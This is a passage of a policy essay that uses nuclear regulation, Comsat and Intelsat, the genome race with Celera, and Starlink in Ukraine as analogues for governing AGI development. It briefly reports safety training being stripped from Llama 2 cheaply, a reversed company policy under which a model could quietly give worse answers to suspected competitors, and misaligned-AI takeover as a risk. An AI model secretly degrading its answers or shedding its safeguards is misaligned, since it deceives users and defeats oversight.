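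In 1979, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that some of the old agency's promotional attitude had survived among the regulators after the agency was divided. More recently, many supporters of nuclear power have complained that the regulator is too cautious, because it gets blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cheap, clean electricity. A separate regulator may therefore err toward caution, but legislators can at least see which agency is responsible for safety.

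### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make such a project safer, without taking a side on whether it is a good idea. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to block the training of new models, auditors would examine how the project managed risk, and staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative.

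These features are sensible, but the AEC already had expert advisers, independent commissioners and legislators with a right to information, and it still suppressed safety findings. The change after Fermi suggests that the law could also require the board to publish its safety advice, with only the dangerous details removed.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a government-led American project with continued light regulation. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They rated the risk of misuse as low under a national project and high under light regulation, because a single project could keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. But they thought a national project would be more likely to lead to war or lasting authoritarian rule, and they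 rated the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both cases. Although these ratings are judgements rather than measurements, they show a real trade-off between preventing misuse and avoiding war or authoritarian rule.

In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology and three other technologies. Both AI and nuclear technology have military and civilian uses and are very difficult to develop, and some people think either could threaten humanity's survival. For Vermeer, the most important difference is that nuclear controls apply to physical things, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. These controls have worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built one, and South Africa later gave up its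 weapons.

AI also depends on a scarce physical input, the specialised chips that developers use in huge numbers to train the most capable models. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of these chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. This bottleneck is arguably narrower than the one for uranium, but much of it lies outside the United States, so Congress could not take it over as it took over Hanford. Chips are also harder to police than plutonium, because they have many harmless uses and an inspector can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. Vermeer warns that controls on hardware may fail if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

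A finished AI model is even harder to control. The AEC could demand its plutonium back from a careless laboratory, but no agency can recall a model once others have copied its weights. Vermeer notes that the United States lost its nuclear monopoly within a few years despite strict secrecy, and thinks a monopoly on the most advanced AI might be just as unrealistic. Secrecy could still delay rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a separate RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their models from foreign governments without their own government's help, which is probably the best argument for some state involvement.

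Congress would also have to deal with an industry that already exists. At the valuations from their latest share sales, buying Anthropic and OpenAI would cost about $2.75 trillion, while the whole Manhattan Project cost less than $40 billion in today's money. The constitution requires fair compensation for property that the government takes, and the 1946 act let dissatisfied owners collect half of the official valuation at once and sue for the rest. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists disputes over patents, competition law and liability as further obstacles. It also argues that even China, which can force companies to cooperate much more easily, has reason not to nationalise its laboratories, because they could lose their best engineers.

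A president might not need to buy the companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government direct where scarce supplies go and require companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a president might use it to reserve so much computing power for a public project that private developers could no longer train leading models. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this.

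According to the Cairo Review, a sudden takeover is unlikely, and the government is more likely to tighten its control in stages. It would first require information from the companies, then require its permission for some releases, and then bring the companies into classified work, while shareholders kept their shares. This would cost far less than nationalisation and keep several developers in business. But it could leave the public with fewer safeguards than in 1946. Congress had to pass a law to create the atomic monopoly, and it used that law to set up a joint committee, court review and a 90-day wait before civilian licences. If officials gain similar power through contracts and emergency orders, Congress may never have a chance to demand safeguards in return.

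## Communications satellites: a private company designed by Congress

With satellites, Congress did write the safeguards first. In 1962, nearly three years before the first commercial communications satellite, it created a private company called Comsat. The law specified who could own Comsat's shares, who would choose its directors, and which of its decisions needed a regulator's approval.

### Telstar and the question of ownership

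In 1960 AT&T asked the FCC for permission to launch an experimental satellite, which it planned to follow quickly with a commercial system. The government had no policy for such a request, according to Whalen's *Communications Satellites*, a short history for NASA. AT&T paid for the satellite, Telstar, but had no rocket of its own, so NASA launched it at AT&T's expense. The Delta rocket that carried Telstar combined the Thor, a missile developed for the Air Force, with an upper stage from the government's Vanguard programme.

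Telstar went up on 10 July 1962, while the Senate was debating who should own such satellites. That day Vice President Lyndon Johnson and AT&T's chairman, Frederick Kappel, spoke by satellite for two minutes on all three television networks. They talked about the need for government and industry to work together, according to Invention & Technology's *Telstar*.

AT&T proposed 50 to 100 satellites like Telstar and about 25 ground stations, SpaceNews reports. The Kennedy administration expected AT&T to use its power to squeeze out competitors, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Kennedy also wanted a quick success in the space race and a network that would reach developing countries before they turned to the Soviet Union, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). AT&T earned most of its overseas revenue from calls to Europe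 and had little reason to build such a network. Telstar also moved across the sky, so ground stations needed expensive equipment to follow it. Hughes Aircraft was working on a *geosynchronous* satellite, which stays above one point on the equator. Three of these could cover most of the world.

Congress had three options. Senator Robert Kerr wanted the *carriers*, the companies that already sold telephone and telegraph service, to own the system. Senator Estes Kefauver wanted public ownership. Kennedy proposed a mixed company with private shareholders and some public control. His departments disagreed. The Defense Department preferred private ownership because it thought a new law would take too long. The State Department wanted to handle foreign negotiations itself, and the Justice Department worried about monopoly.

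### The "giveaway"

Ten Democratic senators opposed Kennedy's bill, according to *Turning Point*, a history published by the Senate. Led by Wayne Morse of Oregon, they argued that taxpayers had paid for the technology and that AT&T would get the profits. The Texas Observer (1962) called the bill "the biggest giveaway in American history". The senators were at least as worried about monopoly as about money. Bernard Fensterwald, who ran the staff of Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee, recalled in *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald* (1985) that antitrust was the major issue.

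Leonard Marks, one of the people Kennedy chose to set up the company, partly supported the senators' account. He told the COMSAT History Project that the government had invested hundreds of millions of dollars and handed over the results for free. But Whalen, in *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965*, found that AT&T and Hughes had developed most of the satellite technology privately. Hughes began its geosynchronous design with its own money in 1959, two years before NASA gave it a contract. The "giveaway" charge seems stronger for the rockets than for the satellites, though the companies had to pay for launches.

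The opponents used a *filibuster*, talking for so long that the Senate could not vote. Two-thirds of the senators voting could end one, but this had not happened since 1927. Most Southern senators supported the bill, but they relied on filibusters to block civil rights laws and didn't want to weaken the tactic. Time's *The Congress* reports that the majority leader, Mike Mansfield, asked Richard Russell of Georgia for his vote. Russell refused but did not try to influence his Southern followers. On 14 August the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end the debate. Because ten senators did not vote, Mansfield needed 60 votes instead of 67.

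The next day the Senate rejected Morse's proposal for a government satellite authority by 73 to 13, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act on 31 August.

### What the act required

Comsat was to be a company "for profit" and not a government agency. The section of the act titled *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, in a copy published by the Japanese space agency JAXA, divided control as follows:

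- **Shares.** The carriers together could own up to half of the voting shares. No other shareholder could own more than 10%.
- **Directors.** The carriers elected six of the fifteen directors and the other shareholders elected six. The President appointed three, with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not fill all six of the carriers' seats.

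The FCC had much more power over Comsat than a telephone regulator usually had. Another part of the act, *Federal Coordination, Planning, and Regulation*, required the FCC's approval for the system's technical design, any large addition to it, and any further borrowing or sale of shares. The FCC also had to make Comsat buy equipment competitively, treat all carriers equally, and let customers benefit from lower costs.

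Comsat had to tell the State Department about its negotiations with foreign organisations and listen to the department's advice. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee wanted the department to conduct or supervise foreign agreements, but lost by 56 votes to 19. The attorney general could sue the company for acting against the purposes of the act, and Congress reserved the right to change or repeal the law.

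Comsat sold its shares in 1964 at $20 each and raised $200 million. It first planned to put dozens of satellites in medium orbit, but it rejected a joint design from AT&T and RCA and chose Hughes's geosynchronous satellite. Limiting AT&T's control of Comsat had made room for this better idea from a competitor. The Hughes satellite, Early Bird, was launched in April 1965 and could carry 240 telephone calls at a time across the Atlantic.

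### Did the presidential directors matter?

If the carriers' six directors disagreed with the other shareholders' six, the President's three could decide the vote. There is little evidence on whether they ever did. The act gave them no veto and no duty to report to the President. Presidents chose people such as Frederic Donner, a former chairman of General Motors, and the union leader George Meany. Ronald Reagan nominated Neal Freeman, a television producer who had been Washington editor of the conservative magazine *National Review*, according to The American Presidency Project's *Nomination of Neal B. Freeman To Be a Member of the Board*. They might bring useful outside views, but it is unclear how they would have learned what the public wanted from a satellite company.

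The evidence about the FCC is much better. David Acheson, Comsat's general counsel from 1967, complained in *Interview with David C. Acheson* (1985) that the FCC's staff wanted to oversee everything from satellite design to salaries. His job was to resist them, so he may have exaggerated. But he accepted that their main concern was legitimate. They wanted to know whether the public needed every new satellite, because Comsat, like the Bell companies, could earn more by owning more equipment. Later the FCC made Comsat put its domestic business in a separate subsidiary, so that its international monopoly could not subsidise that business.

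### What the carriers did with their shares

AT&T named three of the carriers' directors on Comsat's board, and the telecommunications company ITT probably named two, as Comsat's corporate secretary recalled in *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984). The carriers were Comsat's main customers and owners, but they also laid undersea cables, which made them its main competitors.

At first this helped. European telephone authorities did not know whether to take the new company seriously, and AT&T told them that it would use the satellites. But once the system worked, the carriers urged the same authorities to commit their traffic to new cables. ITT's directors also complained at board meetings when Comsat opposed their cable applications.

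AT&T's directors were more careful, and Acheson did not think they improperly influenced the board. But AT&T had influence without trying, because Comsat wanted to lease it domestic satellites. Some managers were therefore afraid to challenge it over cables or push it off the board, and Acheson remembered them "dithering" for three or four years. The limits on shares and votes could not remove this influence, because it came from AT&T's being a customer.

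ITT sold out first, when the shares were at $81, about four times the original price. The FCC then pressed AT&T to sell, but the shares had fallen to about $43 by the time AT&T agreed. These gains give the "giveaway" argument some support. Taxpayers received no shares simply for being taxpayers, although members of the public could buy half of the original shares on the same terms as the companies.

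In 1969 Congress tied the carriers' board seats to their shareholdings, so that they would lose seats as they sold shares and have none reserved for them below 8%. The carriers' joint control had lasted only about a decade, but presidents went on appointing directors for much longer, and George H. W. Bush was still filling a seat in 1990. By then Comsat had competitors that faced no such rules. A report on the repeal bill in the U.S. Congress said the provisions on ownership and governance were "unnecessarily intrusive" and made it harder for Comsat to raise money. The provisions ceased to apply on 17 March 2000, according to GovInfo, and the defence company Lockheed Martin bought Comsat later that year.

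### Intelsat and the shrinking American share

Comsat also represented the United States in Intelsat, the international organisation that owned the satellites. According to *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (Pelton, 2025), the American government had first considered separate agreements with each country, but the Europeans negotiated together and insisted on a shared organisation. Pelton worked for both Comsat and Intelsat.

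The founders signed a temporary agreement in 1964. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States about 61%. Countries that joined later could together hold at most 17%, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below 61% × 0.83, or about 50.6%. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, but that would allow it to fall slightly below half.)

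The most important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, not just a majority. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but could not block it if those three sided with the Americans. Pelton instead remembers the rule as requiring three other members to agree, whatever their shares. In both accounts, the committee usually looked for consensus.

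NASA wanted an improved version of Early Bird for its space missions. The Swiss representative on Intelsat's committee, Reinhold Steiner, objected that this would delay a larger satellite that more of Europe could use. The committee approved NASA's satellite after a heated debate. Comsat both managed Intelsat and held the American votes, so the other members had reason to wonder whose interests it was serving.

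The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and gave the other members much more control.

| | Temporary agreement, 1964–73 | Permanent agreements, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 61%, and always more than half | At most 40% |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition ending in 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

The United States had knowingly given up later influence in exchange for control over the first decisions, expecting its technological lead to shrink. By the late 1990s its share was about a fifth.

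Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, just before the Moon landing. Its price for a telephone circuit fell from $64,000 a year in 1965 to about $10,000 in the early 1980s, a drop of roughly 93% after inflation. But many of its members were national telephone monopolies, which kept their own prices high and used the savings to subsidise other services. International control of the satellites gave callers no control over those monopolies. Private competitors applied to enter the market in the 1980s, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

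### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's report, by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, takes early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI. A few allied countries would sign a temporary agreement, and the United States would have the most votes but need some support from other members for major decisions. As with Intelsat, private companies could do the technical work under contract. This arrangement might appeal to an American government that would reject an equal vote for every country.

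Hadshar and MacAskill argue only that Intelsat deserves consideration if there is to be such a project, not that the project is a good idea. They list several ways AGI differs from satellites. It would matter more to armies, which could make the United States less willing to share it. Governments had paid for much of the early satellite technology and controlled all the rockets, while companies own most AI. But the United States needs Dutch and Taiwanese companies for its chips, so its allies would have more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* warned that a project with many members might be unable to stop the technology from spreading.

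MacAskill went further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. His proposed project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, which could give it time to work on safety, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. He also wanted the project to make dictatorship less likely in the leading country. Voting shares alone would not do this, because a president could ignore them and seize the data centres on American soil, so his plan also divides control over the computers and model weights among members. MacAskill was not confident in all of the plan, and in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026) he called it closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications.

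Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and the leading AI companies. He mentioned Intelsat but thought the F-35 fighter jet was a better comparison, since allies shared its cost and received access according to their contributions. He acknowledged that the F-35 was notorious for delays and overspending. In his judgement, the partnership ranked above both private companies and a purely American project on legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility.

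One of Belfield's arguments has weakened since 2024. He expected the most advanced AI to become so expensive that companies might need governments to share the cost. The largest technology companies have so far raised the money without government help, which gives them less reason to accept public partners. Comsat's investors could not negotiate over public involvement, because Congress set the terms before the company existed.

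### Satellites threatened nobody's survival

The first Intelsat III satellite was lost in a failed launch in 1968, and Comsat launched another. An AI project might not get a second attempt. Hadshar and MacAskill's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026) includes a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with harmful goals, among the possible outcomes.

This affects how the votes should work. Under Intelsat's temporary rules, any major decision could pass with 73.5% of the votes, so members with just over a quarter of the votes could be outvoted. That was reasonable when the dispute was about which satellite to build first. If the same members thought that training a new AI model could kill their citizens, they would probably want a veto. Belfield describes a way to give them one in a separate proposal for controlling chips, in which the chips would not start a large training run until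 every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. But a veto for everyone would also let one member stop the project for selfish reasons, and the United States might then prefer to build AGI alone.

A temporary agreement like Intelsat's is also riskier for AI. Intelsat's members could wait nine years for a fairer deal because the American lead was shrinking and they could eventually build their own satellites. If the leading country used early control of AGI to extend its lead, it might have no reason to renegotiate, and the other members might have no way to force it to. Hadshar and MacAskill leave open whether anyone could enforce the members' promises in that case.

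## The human genome: a public project against a private one

A government that cannot rely on a company's promises can sometimes do the company's work itself. Between 1998 and 2001, a publicly funded project competed with a private company, Celera Genomics, to sequence the human genome. The genome is a person's full set of DNA, about three billion chemical letters, and *sequencing* it means working out their order.

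The US government launched the Human Genome Project in 1990 and planned to finish it by 2005. Laboratories in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China also took part. *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* describes the project as a $3 billion effort. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing.

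In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years. The instrument maker Perkin-Elmer put in about $200 million, according to the Financial Times' *Rival strategies race to unravel genetic code* (1998). Venter later put the cost at more than $1 billion, but that included developing a sequencing machine that both projects used. The budgets are also hard to compare because the public project's money paid for maps of the genome and for sequencing other species, and Celera could use the results for free.

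The public project cut the genome into pieces of about 150,000 letters, worked out where each piece belonged, and then sequenced the pieces one by one. Celera skipped the mapping, broke the whole genome into small fragments at random, and had a computer join the ones that overlapped. This was faster, but the genome contains many repeated stretches, which a computer can easily put in the wrong place.

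### Free data and paid data

The public project released its data for free every day. Its leaders had agreed to do this in Bermuda in 1996, and the policy became known as the Bermuda Principles. The practice came from biologists studying a small worm, who shared unfinished data to catch errors and avoid repeating each other's work. Daily release also made patents harder to get, because nobody can patent a sequence that is already public unless they add something new, such as a medical use.

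The project's leaders enforced the policy by threatening to exclude laboratories that didn't follow it. Germany had planned to give its companies early access to German data. In 1997 two American officials wrote to the German ministry that this would mean Germany was "not, in fact, participating" in the project. Within a year, the ministry dropped the early-access plan for human sequencing.

Celera intended to sell subscriptions to its database, patent a limited number of important genes, and release its data every three months. Critics objected that this was much slower than daily release. Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", as *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* reports. Celera never made the quarterly releases. Francis Collins, who led the American public effort, had warned a House committee in June 1998 that Celera's shareholders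 might decide to stop giving the data away.

### The response to Celera

Congress had to decide whether the public project was still worth funding. Venter suggested that the public scientists could sequence the mouse instead. Collins and his colleagues argued that Celera's method would leave gaps and that the company's promises were not binding. The House committee accepted that both efforts should continue.

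Within days of Venter's announcement, Wellcome had promised another £110 million over seven years, which brought its total to £205 million and doubled its share of the sequencing to one third. It also threatened to challenge patents on DNA sequences, according to *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* (1998) from the Sanger Centre, the British laboratory that did the sequencing for Wellcome. American funders later gave three university centres $81.6 million, as the Progress Educational Trust's *human genome project ahead of schedule* reports.

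The project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to publish a rough draft first. By March 2000 it had put two billion letters in the public domain, according to the Sanger Centre's *Two-thirds of Human Genome Given to Researchers Worldwide* (2000).

On 26 June 2000 President Clinton announced a joint success, with Collins and Venter beside him and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, speaking by satellite. Neither side had a finished genome. Collins said the public project had sequenced about 85% of the genome (White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England*, 2000). He told reporters at a briefing that Ari Patrinos, an Energy Department official, had arranged the truce over beer and pizza at Patrinos's house (White House, 2000). Both sides published their drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped at its draft, while the public project continued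 until 2003.

### Who sped up whom?

When asked at the same briefing how Celera would make money from public data, Venter said he hoped it wouldn't, because the company had "independently sequenced the genome". This was misleading because Celera had combined its own fragments with the public project's data, as *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* notes. The trade publication Bioprocess Online, in *Human genome sequence declared finished at White House ceremony* (2000), considered Celera well ahead but thought it might not have finished so soon without the public data.

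The public project's leaders were similarly reluctant to credit Celera. The Sanger Centre's *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000* (1999) attributed the faster schedule to cooperation between British and American laboratories and to more resources. But Wellcome had mentioned the new company when it announced its extra funding, so at least some of those resources were a response to Celera. Each side therefore probably sped up the other, though Celera gained directly from public data and the public project gained mainly because its funders were alarmed.

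### What Celera's restrictions cost

Until the public project caught up in 2003, some genes were available only from Celera. Academics could use them free for non-commercial research if they agreed not to redistribute the data. Drug companies paid $5–15 million a year for the database, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence.

In *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (2012), the economist Heidi Williams tested whether such restrictions hold back later research. She compared 1,682 genes that Celera sequenced first with 2,851 other genes sequenced in the same year.

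| By 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least a possible link to a disease or trait | 40% | 56% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the public project had sequenced some medically important genes early and Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams therefore adjusted for how many papers scientists had written about each gene before 2001. The gap in papers fell from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the gap in diagnostic tests from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

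She also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public. She then compared Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with those it sequenced in 2003. The two groups had attracted similar interest beforehand, but knowledge about the 2003 group stayed roughly a year behind for the rest of the period.

Williams summarised the reduction in later research and products as 20–30%. Her estimates for papers alone range from about 12% to 45%, depending on the method, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Scientists may also have switched to other genes instead of doing less research overall. She did not try to judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera, which may have led to the whole genome being sequenced a couple of years sooner.

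The restriction mattered even though it was short and everyone knew the data would soon be free. One explanation is that a company with an idea for a test had to reveal it to Celera to get a licence, and Celera could then develop something similar. Academics were also unsure what the terms allowed. One told Williams she didn't know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

### Why patents had less effect

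Williams later studied gene patents with the economist Bhaven Sampat and got a very different result. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams 2019) matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful patent applications with later research and investment. Patented genes had been more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would be misleading. To help address this, Sampat and Williams used the fact that some patent examiners approve more applications than others, so an application's success depends partly on which examiner happens to review it. On average, gene patents had no important effect on later innovation.

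Both results can be true because the restrictions were different. A patent stops people from using an invention without permission, but anyone can read about the invention in the patent document. A scientist could read a patented sequence and start work, and patent owners rarely sued academic researchers. Celera, by contrast, made people accept its terms before they could see its data. Sampat and Williams compared sequences that were mostly public whether or not the patent was granted, so their method could not measure the harm from restricting access by contract.

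Their result is also an average, and some patents did cause trouble. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop other American laboratories from selling tests for them, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that naturally occurring DNA cannot be patented.

Leading AI developers mostly resemble Celera rather than a patent holder. They keep their best models' weights secret and sell access under terms that typically forbid customers from training competing models. In mid-2026 Anthropic introduced a policy that could make its model give worse answers, without warning, to users who seemed to be training competing models. It reversed the policy after criticism, according to Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*.

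### When a public competitor works

The public project limited Celera's power by making the same product available for free, without anyone ordering Celera to publish its data, lower its prices or give up its patents. Suppose a drug company would pay $10 million a year for the genome. Without a public version, Celera could collect $100 million from it over ten years. With a free version due in two years, it could collect at most $20 million. Venter said his customers knew the data would become public within two years but "didn't want to wait for it".

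This worked because several conditions let the public project keep up. Celera's parent company sold the new sequencing machines to both sides. Wellcome could promise more money within days, without waiting for a legislature. Most importantly, the amount of work was fixed. Once the public project had sequenced a gene and published it, no company could ever restrict that sequence.

Competition also led the public project to put a draft with more gaps ahead of the finished genome, to avoid falling behind. A few errors in a draft did little harm, and the scientists corrected many of them by 2003. Cutting corners in a race to build dangerous AI could do much more damage.

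The public side of the genome contest was also only partly under democratic control. Congress controlled the American money and held a hearing on whether to keep spending it, but Wellcome is a private charity that answers to its trustees. A rich foundation with different aims could have used the same freedom to support a closed database.

### Public AI

The security expert Bruce Schneier and others want governments to compete with AI companies in the same way. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* calls for publicly funded models that anyone could build on, run by an open and accountable agency. Private developers could still sell their own models but would have to match the public ones on price, quality and ethics. Officials and citizens would also have a say in questions that companies now settle alone, such as whether to train on copyrighted books.

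The best-known public model is Switzerland's Apertus, which two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They published the training data and methods as well as the weights. The wider Swiss programme had about 20 million francs in grants, plus time on a public supercomputer. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, or weights, and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed at six operations per parameter per token:

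6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Apertus therefore used roughly a third as much computing as a leading private model from two and a half years earlier. Apertus scored about as well as Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024, on general language tests, but it was weaker at mathematics and programming.

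The European Union has a larger plan. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for four or five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and in early 2026 EU governments changed the law to allow them. Microsoft invests about as much as the whole fund every two months. Private investors would pay for much of the construction, so it is unclear how much the public would control what the centres do. The plan also provides computers rather than a model, and companies could use the computers to build closed products.

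In 2023, a US government task force recommended that Congress spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing power and data. Microsoft invests that much in about a week. The National Science Foundation began a smaller pilot in January 2024 that has supported hundreds of projects. But the pilot relies partly on computing and services donated by companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, so it can hardly act as an independent check on them.

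None of these efforts comes close to repeating what the Human Genome Project did to Celera. The sums are too small, and AI has no equivalent of the finished genome sequence to publish. A public laboratory that matched today's best model would have to match a better one within months. A weaker public model can still be useful to schools, hospitals and small companies, and it limits what developers can charge for simple tasks. But private companies already provide much of this competition, since Meta and DeepSeek have published the weights of models at least as capable as Apertus.

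Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, proposes a *research commons*, in which universities, companies, governments and charities would pool money, computers and staff. He accepts it could not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes scarcity would push researchers towards ideas the companies overlook. DeepSeek's success with limited resources gives this some support. But Celera built its product partly from public data and gave little back, and AI companies could do the same with a commons. They could copy its best ideas within weeks and run them on far more chips.

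### The danger of publishing everything

In June 2000 the main fear about the genome was that employers and insurers would discriminate against people with risky genes. Congress could deal with this separately, and in 2008 it passed a law against such discrimination. Open-weight AI models are harder to make safe with a later law, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Doing the same to a more capable model could help someone design a biological weapon.

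Konwinski takes these risks seriously but thinks secrecy makes them worse. He argues that medicine and aviation became safer because many people could look for mistakes and challenge them. This is a good argument for letting outside researchers study powerful models, but a weaker one for publishing the weights, because nobody can withdraw every copy of a faulty model the way an airline can ground a faulty aircraft.

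A public AI model strong enough to compete with private ones may be too dangerous to publish, while one that is clearly safe to publish is probably well behind them and does little to limit their makers' power. A public laboratory could instead keep the weights and offer supervised access, but researchers would then need its permission, which is the problem Lovén raised about public computing centres. It could also wait to publish each model until equally capable ones were available elsewhere, which would add little danger but come too late to break a company's lead.

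## Starlink: a private network in a war

The Human Genome Project could compete with Celera because its laboratories were already at work when Celera appeared. But when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, no government had a satellite network that could give a moving army fast internet. The American rocket company SpaceX had one, called Starlink. Ukrainian troops came to rely on it, so SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, ended up making decisions about the war that governments normally make.

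### A bet that NASA helped to rescue

Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and put in about $100 million of his own money. Its first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times between March 2006 and August 2008, and Musk has said the company could barely afford a fourth attempt. The fourth launch reached orbit in September 2008, and that December NASA gave SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station.

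NASA had supported SpaceX since August 2006, when it agreed to pay $278 million as the company met set targets. It made a similar agreement with Rocketplane Kistler and ended it a year later because Kistler couldn't raise enough private money. But NASA only wanted a cheaper way to reach the space station, so unlike Congress with Comsat, it did not ask for seats on the board, limits on share ownership or a say in what SpaceX later did with its rockets.

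Starlink, which began launching in 2019, was a second risky bet. Its rival OneWeb went bankrupt in March 2020, and the British government and an Indian company bought it for $1 billion. In August 2022 the FCC refused Starlink a rural broadband subsidy of about $885 million because it doubted the network could deliver the promised service. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, the company does not usually insure its rockets or satellites, so it bears the loss when one fails. Outsiders also bear some risk, because a chain of collisions could make whole orbits unusable for years.

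At the end of September 2026, Starlink had 13.6 million consumer subscribers and about 11,100 satellites (Keith, *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%*, 2026). It has more users than subscribers because a household may share one subscription and the count excludes customers with individually negotiated contracts, such as armies and airlines. Rojas's *A Falcon 9 launch pushed one broadband fleet past 11,000 satellites* (2026) put Starlink's share of all working satellites at roughly two thirds. BGR's *SpaceX Just Hit An Important Milestone After Launching More Starlink Satellites* put it at about 70% when the fleet passed 10,000.

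Musk alone controls all of this. According to the prospectus, he would hold about 82.4% of shareholder votes after the sale and could choose most of the board. SpaceX has also owned his AI company, xAI, since February 2026.

### Four decisions about Ukraine

Two days after the invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Musk for help on Twitter, and Musk switched on Starlink within hours. SpaceX donated the first terminals, the dishes that connect users to the satellites. Poland, the United States, Germany and others supplied more, and by April 2025 Ukraine had received over 50,000.

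The first dispute concerns Crimea, which Russia seized in 2014. In a 2023 biography, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there in September 2022 to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian warships. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it. Isaacson then conceded that his account was wrong. Musk first defended the refusal by saying that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. A few days later he added that American sanctions prohibited service in Crimea and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to provide it.

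The second dispute is more serious because it concerns coverage that Ukrainian troops already had. The Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) reprints a Reuters investigation based partly on three people who knew of the order. They said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later recaptured the town.

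Reuters could not establish why Musk gave the order or how long the outage lasted. One source dated it to 30 September 2022, the day Russia declared that it had annexed Kherson and three other regions. All three sources believed that Musk feared nuclear retaliation. SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error, and Musk had written a few months earlier, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence that coverage stopped is fairly strong, since people on both sides of the connection described the outage, but the evidence about Musk's motive is weaker.

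The Pentagon contract came in June 2023. Until then, Ukraine's service depended on private donations and a contract with an American aid agency, according to SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023). SpaceX had told the Pentagon in September 2022 that it could not keep paying for the service indefinitely. The Pentagon published few details of the contract. Isaacson wrote that the new arrangements let the US government decide how Ukraine could use the military version of the service, which would have taken that decision away from Musk.

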